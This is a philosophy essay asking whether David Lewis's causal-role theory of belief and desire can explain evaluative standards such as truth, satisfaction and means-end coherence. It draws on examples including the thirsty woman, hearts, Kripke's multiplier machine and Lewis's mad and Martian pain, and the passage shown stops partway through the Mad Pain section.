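# Can causal-role theories of belief and desire explain evaluative standards?

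## What is the causal-role theory of belief and desire, and what is it being asked to explain?

According to causal-role functionalism, a state is a belief or a desire because of its typical causes and effects, whatever it consists of physically. The American philosopher David Lewis gave the theory its best-known form in papers of 1966, 1970 and 1972. He drew the causes and effects from commonsense psychology, the everyday theory people use to explain and predict one another's behaviour from what they believe and want. People also call beliefs mistaken, and criticise someone who wants a thing, knows how to get it and does nothing. These judgements rest on evaluative standards, which are measures by which a thing can be correct or incorrect, or good or bad of its kind. Critics of Lewis's theory doubt that causes and effects can explain such standards.

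Suppose a woman who has drunk nothing all afternoon wants water, believes that the kitchen tap will supply it, and walks to the kitchen. Desires for water tend to cause people to go to taps, though a ringing telephone or a stronger wish to finish a chapter may keep them where they are. Now suppose that she has the same desire and belief and nothing better to do, but stays in her chair. It is natural to ask whether something has gone wrong, with her or with the desire. Figures on how often thirsty people go to the tap would not obviously settle that, because a rare event need not be a faulty one. Lewis's theory primarily explains what beliefs and desires tend to cause, and the dispute is over whether it can also explain what it is for something to go wrong in a case like this.

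### From platitudes to a definition

The causal-role theory grew out of a difficulty in behaviourism. Some mid-twentieth-century behaviourists tried to define mental states in terms of dispositions to behave. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004), saying that Amelia is thirsty means that she will be disposed to drink if someone offers her water. But no belief or desire leads to any particular behaviour by itself. Gene may believe that rain is coming and still leave his umbrella at home because he enjoys singing in the rain. A definition of belief therefore has to mention desires, and a definition of desire has to mention beliefs, so behaviourists cannot define either by behaviour alone.

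Lewis kept the link between mental states and behaviour but dropped the demand that talk of mental states be translated into talk of behaviour. *An Argument for the Identity Theory* (1966) uses the example of a combination lock on a bicycle chain. A state of the lock is its unlocked state if setting the combination typically causes it and it typically causes the lock to open when someone pulls gently. This pattern of typical causes and effects is the state's causal role. Someone who takes the lock apart may find a row of slotted discs, and see that setting the combination lines up the slots, which lets the lock open. The alignment of the slots is then the occupant of the role, the physical state that in fact plays it. The alignment is identical to the unlocked state because of what "unlocked" means and what is inside the lock, so nobody has to make a further decision to identify the two.

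*An Argument for the Identity Theory* applies the same reasoning to experiences such as pain. If the meaning of "pain" fixes a causal role, and physiologists find a neural state that plays it, that neural state is pain. Lewis picks out the state by its typical causes and effects, so it can occur without them in unusual cases. A behaviourist needs a strict condition that covers every case, and that condition fails for a perfect actor who pretends all his life to be in pain and for a total paralytic who is in pain but cannot show it.

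The definitions of belief and desire are still circular, because each refers to the other. Lewis removed this circularity with a general method, set out in *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970). *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972) applies the method to the mind and introduces it with a detective story. In a country house, a detective explains how X, Y and Z together murdered Mr Body, saying which of them set the bomb in the attic, which handed over the lead pipe and which fired through the window. His listeners understand him without being told whom the letters stand for, because they take X, Y and Z to be whichever three people did all this. If they then learn that the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard and of no other three people, they have to conclude that X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard.

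Lewis treats commonsense psychology as a story of this kind, with "belief", "desire" and "pain" in place of the three letters. He begins by collecting platitudes, which are statements about the mind that nearly everyone accepts and knows that others accept. Most of them, he suggests, have the form "when someone is in a certain combination of mental states and receives certain stimuli, she tends with a certain probability to go into further mental states and to behave in a certain way". Others only classify mental states, such as the platitude that toothache is a kind of pain. Lewis admits only common knowledge because he wants to extract the meanings of mental words, and the meanings of words are common knowledge.

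The platitudes, joined by "and", make one long sentence, the postulate of the theory:

T(t₁, …, tₙ)

Here t₁ to tₙ are the names of the mental states. Every other word in the postulate must be one people could understand beforehand. For the mind, Lewis requires that these older words be enough to describe stimuli, responses, and the causal relations among them and the inner states.

Now put a variable in place of each mental name. The result, T(x₁, …, xₙ), is a formula with no mental words left in it. A list of n things, or n-tuple, realizes the theory if the formula comes out true when those things fill the places of the variables in order. The claim that there is at least one such list is the Ramsey sentence of the theory, after the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey:

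∃x₁ … ∃xₙ T(x₁, …, xₙ)

Ramsey had noticed that this sentence has exactly the same consequences as the original postulate, if we count only consequences that don't contain the new names. Lewis went further and defined the names, taking t₁ to name the first member of the one n-tuple that realizes the theory, t₂ the second, and so on. The names are all defined at once, as X, Y and Z were.

*How to Define Theoretical Terms* says that a theory's names refer to nothing if nothing fits the theory, as with "phlogiston", or if two different n-tuples fit it. In *Reduction of Mind* (1994), Lewis preferred to say that a name with two candidates is ambiguous. Names can still refer when the theory contains small errors. If the detective puts Y in the attic at 11:17 and the true time was 11:37, the story is strictly true of nobody, but it is close enough to being true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard for the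 names to refer to them. To allow for such errors in psychology, Lewis proposed a looser postulate, which requires only that most of the platitudes hold.

All this rests on a hypothesis about language that Lewis did not claim to have proved, namely that "belief" and "desire" mean what they would have meant if someone had invented them as terms of a new theory. Nobody did, so Lewis calls the story a myth, but a good one if the hypothesis is true. His modest evidence is that the platitudes strike many people as true by definition, which the hypothesis would explain. He came to think that he had made collecting the platitudes sound too easy. In *Reduction of Mind* he compares commonsense psychology to grammar, since people can tell which explanations conform to its principles without being able to recite them.

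### A toy theory with three platitudes

A tiny version of commonsense psychology shows the machinery at work. Suppose that it contains only these platitudes.

1. If something is plain to see, a person who looks tends to come to believe it.
2. Going without water tends to make a person desire to drink.
3. A person who desires an outcome, and believes that some action will bring it about, tends as a result to perform the action.

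Philosophers' full statements of the third platitude spell out qualifications that the toy version covers with the word "tends". *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (Churchland 1981) adds that the person must be able to do the thing, and makes an exception for conflicting desires and preferred strategies. *Folk Psychology is Here to Stay* (Horgan and Woodward 1985) specifies that no other desire overrides this one and that the person does not believe a better way is open to her, and still adds "ceteris paribus", other things being equal.

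There seem to be as many beliefs as there are things to believe, which would call for a great many names. Lewis suggests instead that belief is one state that relates people to propositions, much as temperature in centigrade relates objects to numbers. The toy theory then needs only two names, "belief" and "desire", and its postulate is T(belief, desire). With variables for the names it becomes T(x₁, x₂), the conjunction of three clauses:

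1. If it is plain to see that p, a person who looks tends to come to stand in x₁ to p.
2. Going without water tends to make a person stand in x₂ to the proposition that she drinks.
3. A person who stands in x₂ to p, and in x₁ to the proposition that doing A will bring it about that p, tends as a result to do A.

Lewis's recipe now gives a definition of belief:

belief = the y₁ such that, for some y₂, ∀x₁∀x₂ [T(x₁, x₂) ↔ (x₁ = y₁ & x₂ = y₂)]

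In words, belief is the first member of the only pair of states that satisfies the three clauses, and desire is the second. Clause 3 links the two states to each other, but none of the clauses uses the word "belief" or "desire", so the definitions avoid the circularity that defeated the behaviourist.

The toy theory is too weak to define belief and desire. Say that a person drink-desires a proposition when she desires it and it is the proposition that she drinks. Belief and drink-desire satisfy all three clauses as well as belief and desire do. Going without water causes drink-desire, and drink-desire leads people to do whatever they believe will get them a drink. Since both pairs fit, the definition picks out neither. Adding the platitude that cold tends to make people desire warmth would exclude drink-desire. As *How to Define Theoretical Terms* explains, a stronger theory runs less risk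 that several things realize it but more risk that nothing does. The full body of platitudes is very strong, so Lewis has to allow for a few of them being false.

The theory also lacks an account of inference. The thirsty woman can't see that a tap will run before she turns it, so she relies on what she remembers of taps. To cover this, the theory would need something like Churchland's law that a person who believes p, and believes that if p then q, will also believe q, "barring confusion, distraction, etc."

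The toy theory is crude, but it shows how a desire can explain an action. Suppose someone says that the woman walked to the kitchen because she wanted water and believed that the tap would supply it. The speaker states no law connecting the belief and desire to the walk, but on Lewis's account, saying that she has them implies one. She can have a belief and a desire only if some states play the roles of belief and desire, which means they produce behaviour in the lawful way that clause 3 describes. If she stays in her chair, there is no walk to explain, but clause 3 is still true because it describes only a tendency.

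### Why the occupant can vary

Clauses 1 to 3 don't limit what kind of thing can fill the places of x₁ and x₂. Lewis assumes that in humans these are patterns of activity in nerve cells, but the definition also allows currents on a silicon chip or, in an example from *Reduction of Mind*, the jangling of a vast number of beer cans. He allows that different states may play the roles in different species, and even in different people, and mentions animals, space aliens and artificial intelligences as creatures in which the states might differ. The identities that scientists discover between mental and physical states must therefore carry a restriction. Desire-in-humans is one physical state, and desire-in-Martians may be another.

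He also warns against finding differences too easily. Two mechanical calculators of the same design might each store a carried number in one of two registers, selected by a switch. If the switches are set differently, a carried seventeen is in register A of one machine and register B of the other. It would be wrong to conclude that different states play the role in the two machines, because in both the role is played by the state of having seventeen in whichever register the switch selects.

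Philosophers disagree about what the word "desire" names when different states play the causal role in different creatures. Lewis uses it for the state that plays the role in a given kind of creature, while others use it for the property, shared by all desirers, of having some state or other that plays the role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these positions realizer functionalism and role functionalism. Lewis said he did not know whether he was a functionalist, because writers used the term in both ways. The choice matters little for the question of standards, since on both views a state counts as a desire because of its causal role. It matters more that the role is defined by typical causes and effects. Lewis's account determines an individual's mental states largely by what is statistically normal in a population, as Edward Elliott observes in *Of Mice and Madmen*, so it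 allows for even a madman whose states have quite abnormal causes and effects.

### Which standards need explaining

Several standards apply to the thirsty woman, and explaining one need not explain the others. Truth is a standard for beliefs. If the water company has shut off the supply, her belief about the tap is false, even if she has good grounds for it. A desire is satisfied when the desired thing comes about, so hers is unsatisfied if the tap is dry. That does not mean anything is wrong with the desire.

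Coherence between means and ends concerns how an agent's beliefs and desires fit with one another and with what she does. Suppose she wants water more than anything else and believes that she need only walk to the kitchen tap to get it. She is coherent if she walks there and incoherent if she stays in her chair, even if the tap is in fact dry. Judging whether someone is a good agent also involves judging how she forms her beliefs, what she notices and which ends she gives weight to. A man who efficiently arranges his life around never stepping on a crack in the pavement is coherent in this sense, but few people would consider him a model agent.

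In *The Teleological Theory of Representation*, the British philosopher David Papineau argues that truth and satisfaction are not easy cases, even though the platitudes are already stated in terms of believing that p and desiring that p. Suppose we represent what a person believes or desires by a set of possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. A causal law can then link the sets that go with her beliefs and desires to the action she performs. A belief is true, and a desire is satisfied, exactly when the actual world belongs to its set, but the law predicts the action equally well whether or not it does. So the functionalist could use the sets as labels for causal roles and make the predictions without using the notions of truth or satisfaction. The same holds of the letter p in clause 3 of the toy theory.

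An explanation of any of these standards must leave room for failure, because something isn't a standard if nothing could fall short of it. The explanation must also not assume the standard it is meant to explain.

Papineau gives a clear example of a proposal that fails the first test, namely that a belief is true in whatever circumstances cause it. An ice-cream, a plastic imitation or a hologram can each cause the belief that there is an ice-cream in front of you. If the proposal were right, all three would make the belief true, and the plastic one could never fool anyone. Similarly, if a desire were for whatever it brings about, every unwelcome side effect would be part of what the person wanted.

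The second test rules out the claim that a desire ought to cause whatever it would cause in a rational person, if "rational" means "reasoning as one ought". On that reading, the claim is true but explains nothing. Hedges in psychological laws can raise the same problem. Churchland's law of inference, for example, makes an exception for confusion. If a psychologist could describe confusion in neutral terms, the law is an ordinary causal one. But if "confused" merely means "thinking worse than one should", the law already includes any standard of good inference that someone derives from it.

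Passing both tests is not enough to yield a standard. People can depart from the average height in a town, and a statistician can calculate it without assuming that anyone should be tall, yet a short person has not failed at anything. A similar doubt applies to a reply that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to many functionalists, who regard the principles of commonsense psychology as idealizations, like Boyle's law for gases. On this view, the principles describe what normal people would do under ideal conditions and do not prescribe anything. This may well be the right way to read them, but a real gas that departs from Boyle's law is not at fault, so these functionalists still have to find the standards elsewhere or explain them away.

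Different kinds of failure also need different explanations. The philosopher Josefa Toribio distinguishes malfunction from what she calls mindless misrepresentation, in which a working system gets something wrong but is not responsible for the mistake, and from cognitive error, for which the system is responsible. A thirsty woman who reaches for a hologram of a glass has working eyes and is not to blame for her mistake. If she walks to the tap past a large notice about the water supply, which she has read and put out of her mind, she seems responsible for her error. A theory that explains malfunctions such as broken eyes might not explain this kind of error.

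The whole dispute also involves a distinction between being good of a kind and having a normative reason, which is a consideration that counts in favour of acting, believing or desiring in some way. If a patient must not drink before an operation, her thirst may still be an excellent specimen of thirst, because lack of water caused it and it steadily inclines her to drink. But she has a strong reason not to drink. Similarly, a picklock can be very good of its kind without giving anyone a reason to break into a house. So even if a desire that never moves anyone could be shown to be a bad specimen of desire, showing that its owner has a reason to act on it would take a further argument. The word "ought" can express either idea. A mechanic who says that an engine ought to start by now means that an engine in good working order would have started, without implying that the engine has a reason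 to start.

### Roles, functions and the heart

The name "functionalism" can confuse readers because "function" can mean a causal role or a purpose. A causal role is a pattern of typical causes and effects, while a teleological function is what a thing is for. A thing is designed if it is shaped for an effect, whether a maker intends the effect or a process of selection favours it. Regulation is control that detects departures from some condition and acts to reduce them. Design can occur without regulation. For example, a carpenter shapes a wooden doorstop for a purpose, but nothing in the doorstop monitors the door.

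All four are present in the human body. The heart's causal role includes moving blood and making the thump that a doctor hears through a stethoscope, but its teleological function is only to move blood. One common account, which *The Teleological Theory of Representation* adopts, explains the difference by history: a thing's purpose is to do B if and only if the thing is there now because some process of selection favoured earlier things that did B. Hearts exist today because the hearts of earlier animals circulated blood, and the noise was a by-product. In this broad sense, natural selection designed the heart. Regulation is control in the present. When blood pressure falls, receptors in the walls of certain arteries detect the drop, and nerves make the heart beat faster until the pressure recovers.

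During ventricular fibrillation the heart muscle quivers and moves almost no blood. Circulating blood is still the heart's purpose, so a doctor can describe it as failing. On the account from past selection, that purpose depends on what earlier hearts did, so nothing that happens to this patient's heart can change it. The account therefore allows for failure, and it refers only to what happened and what was copied, without assuming a notion of a good heart. A definition in Lewis's style, "the organ that typically circulates the blood", would also count the quivering organ as a heart, since hearts in general do circulate blood. But hearts in general also thump, and we cannot tell from a list of their typical effects whether a silent, motionless heart is failing because it does not circulate blood or because it does not thump.

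## Why would a causal role fail to say what a state ought to do?

Critics of causal-role functionalism think that a list of desire's typical effects doesn't establish what desire ought to do, just as a list of the heart's typical effects doesn't establish what the heart ought to do. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. On the causal-role account, a desire that p tends to cause a person to do what she believes will bring it about that p.
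2. This is a tendency like any other, such as a river's tendency to erode its bank.
3. A tendency that fails to show itself is not thereby at fault.
4. The platitudes that define the causal role do not mention design or regulation.
5. So the account yields no ought fact about desires, meaning a fact about what a desire should do as distinct from what it does or tends to do.

If the argument is sound, Lewis can describe the thirsty woman who stays in her chair as unusual, but nothing in his theory implies that she or her desire is defective.

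### Who holds the premises

The premises come from writers with different aims, some of whom would reject the conclusion. Lewis himself accepts the first premise, which is clause 3 of the toy theory.

The second premise fits the philosopher Robert Cummins's account of dispositions in *Functional Analysis* (1975). On his view, to say that something has a disposition is to say that it would behave in a certain lawlike way if certain events occurred. Sugar would dissolve if someone put it in water. A freshwater protozoan has a small sac, the contractile vacuole, that would expel excess water in the right circumstances. Cummins analyzes both dispositions in the same way, and nothing in that analysis implies that the vacuole, unlike the sugar, should do what it is disposed to do.

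A river illustrates the third premise. If engineers line it with concrete, the water still tends to wear away whatever contains it, but the bank may stand for a century and nobody finds fault with the river. Mark Bauer, in *Normativity without Artifice* (2007), makes a similar point about the Moon. Its gravity helps explain the tides and its magnetic field does not, but nobody infers that the gravity is for raising tides. Bauer also gives cases in which a thing has a purpose without the matching tendency. Samuel Langley built a launching apparatus to give his flying machine its initial lift, but the laws of physics ensured that it never could. We can call the apparatus a failure because it was still for providing lift.

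People sometimes say "ought" because of what usually happens. A passenger who knows how fast the trains usually run may say that the ten o'clock from London ought to be in Hull by now. Bauer therefore distinguishes facts from norms by what has to change when a statement and the world do not match, not by the word "ought". Zoologists say that angelfish breed only in clean water. If enough angelfish bred in dirty water, the zoologists would have to give up the generalization, and the fish would have done nothing wrong. But when a footballer handles the ball, the rule stands and the player is at fault. Clause 3 of the toy theory is like the generalization about angelfish, because theorists would have to withdraw it if thirsty people everywhere stopped going to taps.

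Koons and Pruss, in *Must Functionalists Be Aristotelians?*, would not grant the third premise. They defend an Aristotelian view on which a thing's nature includes powers directed towards their own exercise. If it is in a thing's nature to produce some effect in some circumstances, it is supposed to produce that effect, and it fails if it does not. They are willing to apply this even to electrons. In one version of their view, an electron whose spin is a mixture of up and down has two incompatible powers when physicists measure it, so it cannot do everything it should. This view would give desires a standard, but few functionalists will want to accept that electrons have standards too. Koons and Pruss accept that the functionalism they recommend is neither reductive nor physicalist.

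The fourth premise holds because Lewis can define the names of mental states using only words for stimuli, responses and causal relations, without "in order to" or "is supposed to".

The four premises do not by themselves establish the conclusion. Design and regulation are two possible sources of a standard, and the platitudes might contain another. The critic also has to show that nothing else in the causal-role account supplies one, and much of the dispute is about this unstated assumption.

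### Two senses of "function"

This conclusion can seem surprising because functionalists often talk about functions, and a thing that does not perform its function sounds faulty. Elliott Sober, in *Panglossian functionalism and the philosophy of mind* (1985), distinguishes the teleological notion of function, which biologists use, from the notion that functionalists took from Turing machines. A Turing machine is an abstract computer whose table of instructions fixes what it does next for every input and internal state. A state's function in this sense is just its place in the table. Sober argues that some well-known objections to functionalism lose their force if we understand functionalism in the teleological sense. He also warns against assuming, like Voltaire's Dr Pangloss, that everything has a purpose and serves it perfectly. One example is inferring that people must reason well because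 natural selection produced their minds.

David Velleman noticed the same double meaning in a 2007 paper on what the will is good for. According to *Two teleological creation myths*, a commentary on that paper, he points out that functionalist psychologists commonly assume, as a matter of method, that an attitude's function is both its causal role and something it is designed to do, and so ought to do. Velleman then considers whether intentions serve to coordinate people's plans or to give people knowledge of what they are doing, and rejects both stories about their origin. He gives the example of a voter who makes up her mind before she reaches the polling booth. Her intention settles the matter and makes her resist reconsidering, as intentions usually do. But she had no preparations to make, so it is hard to see what she gained by deciding early. So we can know an attitude's causal role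 in some detail and still not know whether it has a purpose.

Suppose someone argues that the function of a desire is to move people to act, that anything that does not perform its function is faulty, and that a desire which moves nobody is therefore faulty. If "function" means causal role, the second premise is false, as the river shows. If it means purpose, the first premise goes beyond anything in Lewis's theory. John Burgess, in *Kripke on Functionalism* (2016), traces the mistake to a common way of teaching the subject. Introductions to functionalism compare the mind with computers, pumps and even mousetraps, which are all made for a purpose, and readers carry the idea of purpose over to the mind without noticing.

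### Functions as contributions to a larger system

A defender of Lewis could try to derive purposes from causal roles, perhaps by saying that a thing's function is whatever it contributes to the workings of a larger system. Cummins developed the best-known account of this kind. He thought that functions explain how the larger system does what it does, and he was reacting against philosophers who thought that a thing's function explains why it is there.

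Take an assembly line that can produce cars. To explain how it does so, an engineer breaks the production of a car into simpler tasks, finds the worker or machine that performs each one, and describes how the tasks fit together. A worker may be able to whistle and do sums as well as tighten bolts. Tightening bolts is her function on the line because the engineer's explanation appeals to it. In general, the function of a component x in a system s is to do F, relative to an analysis A of how s is able to do G, if and only if:

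- x is able to do F in s, and
- A is a good explanation of how s is able to do G, and it relies in part on x's ability to do F.

If G is the circulatory system's ability to carry food and oxygen, the heart's function is to pump. But the definition does not restrict the choice of G. Every part of the circulatory system makes a sound, and together they make a throbbing noise that can speed up or slow down. If G is the ability to make that noise, the heart's function would seem to be making sound. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation* reports a similar objection from Paul Griffiths, that a bit of dirt stuck in a pipe may act as a one-way valve and so would seem to have the function of controlling the flow.

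Cummins replies that some analyses are hardly worth giving. An analysis is more interesting if the abilities of the parts are much simpler than the ability of the whole, if they are different in kind from it, and if the parts need a complex organization to produce it. An analysis of the circulatory noise does badly on these criteria because the noise is just a sound made up of other sounds. He admits that how interesting an analysis is remains a matter of degree.

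These restrictions exclude uninteresting explanations, but the explanations of some harmful abilities satisfy them. A tumour spreads because some of its cells loosen their attachments, others attract blood vessels, and others survive in the bloodstream. None of these cells can do what the tumour does, and the process requires considerable organization. By Cummins's definition, each cell has a function relative to the tumour's ability to spread, yet a cell that stops attracting blood vessels has not failed to do something it ought to do.

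The same freedom of choice applies to desires. The function of the woman's thirst is to send her to the tap relative to her ability to keep herself supplied with water, but to draw her attention from the page relative to her ability to lose the thread of a novel. Both analyses may be correct. To say that her thirst ought to do the first and not the second, we have to explain why her water supply counts and losing the thread doesn't.

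Another difficulty is that Cummins's definition requires a component to be able to perform its function, so a component that completely loses the ability also loses the function. On this definition, Langley's launcher never had the function of providing lift, and a heart in ventricular fibrillation no longer has the function of pumping. We could judge this heart by other hearts, which can pump, but then the standard would come from that comparison rather than from this heart's contribution to its own body.

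Cummins meant his account as a theory of scientific explanation, and none of this counts against it as one. He set aside what designers intend, noting that a device meant to prevent accidents may be unable to prevent any. Other philosophers want the same idea to explain more. *Teleological Functionalism* (1997), a doctoral dissertation, defends the view that a thing's function is its contribution to the performance of the whole, and presents this view as a way to bring norms into the philosophy of mind. It can do so only if something determines what counts as the whole performing well, which a list of the whole's abilities does not.

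### Kripke's machine

The philosopher Saul Kripke raised a closely related problem about computing machines. He sketched it in a footnote in his 1982 book on Wittgenstein and developed it in lectures in 1984. Burgess explains it using a transcript of one of the lectures.

Functionalists often compare a mental process, such as working out thirteen times fourteen in one's head, to a machine running a program. Kripke asks what makes it true that the machine is multiplying. The answer can't be that it gives the product of any two numbers it receives, because every physical machine has a limited memory, makes occasional errors and eventually wears out. Burgess defines another operation, "nultiplication", which gives the product for numbers below some enormous N and zero for the rest. If N is larger than any number anyone will ever enter, a machine that has always given the right products has also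 always given the right results for nultiplication.

Kripke's central point is that a machine can malfunction only as an implementation of a particular program. The natural answer, that the machine would give the product even for larger numbers if it did not break down, therefore already assumes that it is a multiplier. Suppose that a part slips inside a calculator, and from then on it prints zero whenever someone enters a number above 99. The slip broke the calculator if we consider it a multiplier, but repaired it if we consider it a nultiplier with N set at 100. The physical events are the same in both descriptions.

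We know what an ordinary calculator ought to do because its designers meant it to multiply. If an identical machine fell from the sky, no one would have meant it to run one program rather than the other, so its "breakdown" would just be the machine doing something else. Burgess thinks the brain is like the fallen machine. No human designed it, and if a god did, we have not learned the god's intentions. Koons and Pruss add that makers could not supply the standards for minds in general. If a mind could work properly only by working as its maker intended, its maker's own mind would need an earlier maker, and so on without end.

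Kripke aimed the argument mainly at theories that identify mental states with states of a program. Jeff Buechner, in *Does Kripke's Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View of What Computers Are?* (2018), extends it to computers. If he is right, the argument threatens the usual definition of a computer as a physical machine that performs physical computations.

Lewis has a partial answer, since his theory can put commonsense psychology in place of the program. Physical facts settle whether the woman's brain departs from commonsense psychology. But her brain also departs to some degree from countless other theories, and it fits some of them better. One is like commonsense psychology except that thirst stops moving people at five in the afternoon. If she stays in her chair at six, she conforms to that theory exactly. Lewis can explain why we should not use it to decide what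 she desires. "Desire" gets its meaning from commonsense psychology, which, unlike the rival, is close to true of people in general.

That explains why her state counts as a desire, but a state can fit a description imperfectly without falling short of a standard. A cloud that is round enough to be called round may still bulge on one side, and the bulge is not a defect. Anyone who thinks the woman's departure from commonsense psychology is a defect needs a further reason. Philosophers disagree about whether natural selection can provide one. Papineau thinks that selection gives hearts a purpose, while Burgess says that a Darwinian can tell us what the heart does but not what it is for.

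### Can blocked tendencies separate normal from abnormal working?

Perhaps the critic has described causal tendencies too crudely. Salt tends to dissolve in water, but a coating of wax prevents it. We distinguish between what a thing does when left to itself and what it does when something interferes. The psychological platitudes contain the same distinction, in phrases such as "other things being equal". So if the woman stays in her chair because a stroke has paralysed her legs, Lewis can say that the paralysis blocked her desire from having its usual effect. This seems to give him a notion of abnormal working that doesn't rely on purposes.

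A state can be kept from having its usual effects without malfunctioning. The Brains Blog's *Teleological Functions* (2021) compares two stomachs that have stopped digesting, one because its owner is running hard and the blood has gone to her muscles, the other because of poison. Something blocks digestion in both, but only the poisoned stomach is malfunctioning. The blog post explains the difference by saying that the runner's body has a more urgent use for the blood. This is sensible, but it depends on what the organism needs and which needs come first, and a list of things that stop digestion does not contain that information. Similarly, a stronger wish to finish the chapter and a small stroke may both stop thirst from moving the woman. Other things are not equal in either case, but only the stroke is a breakdown.

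Now suppose that nothing interfered and she still didn't move. If clause 3 is a strict law with every exception listed, she is a counterexample to it, and the theorist has to revise the law or deny that she wanted water. If the clause is only probabilistic, she has done something improbable. Neither version of the clause by itself implies that she or her desire has gone wrong.

Koons and Pruss go further and argue that functionalists cannot even define normal working in purely causal terms. Suppose the definition relies on what a person would do if she were in a certain state and received a certain stimulus. Now suppose that she has a bomb strapped to her that would explode in exactly those circumstances, which never arise. She would not do what the definition requires, but she still has a mind, since the bomb never explodes. Excluding outside influences doesn't help, because the bomb could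 be replaced by a disease that would kill her in the same circumstances.

Adding that she must survive does not help either. Koons and Pruss adapt a thought experiment by Harry Frankfurt, in which a manipulator has written a script for someone's mental life and will intervene if she is about to depart from it. She happens to follow the script on her own, so he never intervenes. If she had been in a different state, he would have forced her back to the script. Most claims about what her other states would have led to are therefore false, but she still has a mind.

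They conclude that a psychological theory has to describe how mental states are normally connected, since no theory could list every possible injury. If "normal" means "probable", the definition fails for a visual system so badly damaged that it hardly ever does what it should. If it means "usual for systems of this type", the functionalist must first identify the type, which is what the functions were supposed to do.

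The charge of circularity seems weaker against Lewis than against some other functionalists. He can pick out a population by its species, without mentioning minds, and then ask which states typically play the role of desire in it. One woman with a bomb or a manipulator would make little difference to what is typical of human beings. A mind that is the only one of its kind remains a problem for him. But even if he can define normal working this way, he has only described what usually happens in a population. He hasn't answered the critic's original question of why an exception should count as a failure.

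### Does content bring a standard with it?

A desire for water is about water, whereas a river's tendency isn't about anything. A desire that p is satisfied only if p, and a belief that p is true only if p. Lewis's theory treats belief and desire as relations to propositions, so a defender can say that the theory included standards from the start.

Papineau's worry was that the propositions might serve only as labels for causal roles. Wolfgang Schwarz (2024) gives a reason to think the two are more closely connected. He thinks no state could play the typical role of a desire for coffee but have the content that horses can fly, and the only explanation he can think of is that a state's functional role constrains its content. If he is right, functionalists can derive a state's content from its role, and the condition for its truth or satisfaction from its content.

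A state's causal role may not completely determine its content. Schwarz discusses Robert Stalnaker's example of Mary, who plays the cello at three in the morning to annoy her neighbour Fred. Her dispositions to behave do not determine that her attitudes are about Fred in particular. Functionalists cannot solve this problem by saying that a belief's content is whatever *should* have caused it, an idea that *Teleological Functionalism* discusses as a way to make room for error. That would explain content by appeal to a standard, so it would be circular to then explain the standard by appeal to content.

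Even if roles do fix contents, the critic can reply that a condition for satisfaction is not yet a standard. The woman's desire is unsatisfied if the tap is dry, though nothing is wrong with the desire. A false belief is a mistake, but its content alone doesn't make it one. Suppose the water company has cut off the supply to a house with three people in it. One believes that water will come out of the tap, another hopes so, and the third merely imagines it. All three attitudes have the same false content, but only the believer has made a mistake. The standard therefore depends on the attitude being a belief, and functionalists say that a state is a belief because of its causal role. So the appeal to content leads back to the question of what a causal role can explain.

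Philosophers call this difference between attitudes "direction of fit". Beliefs are supposed to fit the world, whereas the world is supposed to fit desires. Michael Smith tried to explain this in causal terms. Roughly, if someone perceives that p is false, her belief that p tends to disappear, while a desire that p tends to remain and to make her try to bring p about. Critics often object that perceptions are themselves supposed to fit the world, so Smith has explained one case of fit by means of another. *Changing direction on direction of fit* (2012) finds problems with both his analysis and a rival one by Lloyd Humberstone, and concludes that we should understand direction of fit in normative terms. Nick Zangwill's *Normativity and the Metaphysics of Mind* examines the consequences of the more general view that beliefs and desires have normative properties essentially. If that view is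 correct, beliefs and desires do bring standards with them, but a definition that mentions only causes and effects omits part of their nature.

I think defenders of causal-role theories can best respond by describing the effects of false beliefs. Someone who falsely believes the tap works will walk to it and come back thirsty, while someone who merely imagines it works will probably stay where she is. This is a real causal difference between believing and imagining. Because false beliefs tend to frustrate people's desires, people have a good practical motive for caring whether their beliefs are true. But this response makes truth valuable only as a means to getting what one wants, and it leaves open whether anything has gone wrong when a person wants something, knows how to get it and does nothing.

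### Entailment and explanation

The argument's conclusion is that the causal-role account "yields" no ought fact. The argument is convincing if this means that no statement about what a desire ought to do follows logically from the platitudes. But that result is less damaging than it sounds. A complete description of the slotted discs in Lewis's bicycle lock does not entail that the lock is unlocked unless we add a definition of "unlocked". With that definition, the position of the discs explains why the lock is unlocked. Lewis's method depends on definitions that connect one vocabulary with another, and a defender of the account may propose one for "fault" as well.

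On a simple definition, a desire is at fault whenever it does not have the effect that desires of its kind typically have. Together with clause 3, this entails that something is wrong with the desire of the woman in the chair. The definition is bad because it also implies that her desire is at fault when she sensibly finishes the chapter first. But we discover this by testing the definition on examples. It does not follow from the fact that the platitudes lack the word "ought", and a better definition might give the right results.

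A critic would need two states with the same causal role and different standards to show that no definition could work. Bauer comes close with a computer chip that could regulate a lawnmower's carburettor, move a toy dinosaur or control an irrigation system's floodgates. The chip responds to its inputs in the same way in all three devices but has a different job in each. A functionalist can answer that the chip's wider causal role differs in the three cases because the chip is connected to different things. Lewis's roles are wide in this sense, since they include a person's behaviour and the stimuli that affect her.

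A variation on one of Cummins's examples is harder to answer. He imagines a stone that fell from a ruined building onto a mosaic and looks like the pointer of a sundial. In the variation, a mason has carved an exact duplicate and set it beside the stone to tell the time, but nobody has used either yet. Both cast shadows that are an hour off. Although the two now have the same effects, the mason has made a bad sundial, while the fallen stone has not failed at anything.

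If desires could differ in this way, their present causal roles would not determine their standards. But sundials have makers, and philosophers dispute whether a mind's history can make a similar difference. Koons and Pruss, for example, think it plausible that having a mind depends only on local conditions. Unless the critic can give a convincing example of two such desires, roles might still explain standards with the help of some further principle. That principle might come from Lewis's appeal to what is typical of a population, or from his requirement that a person's beliefs and desires should, by and large, make sense of what she does.

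## Does Lewis's theory contain more than bare causes and effects?

Lewis's theory refers both to what is typical of people and to what is rational. So the thirsty woman who stays in her chair might be falling short of what people typically do, or of what it would be rational for her to do.

### Mad pain and Martian pain

Lewis described two imaginary characters in *Mad Pain and Martian Pain* (1980). The madman feels pain as other people do, but his is caused by moderate exercise on an empty stomach. It turns his mind to mathematics and makes him cross his legs and snap his fingers, and he doesn't want to be rid of it. The Martian's pain has the ordinary causes and effects, but he has no nerve cells. When someone pinches him, small cavities in his feet inflate. A theory that identifies pain by its role in each individual implies that the madman is not in pain. One that identifies pain with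 a human brain state implies the same about the Martian.

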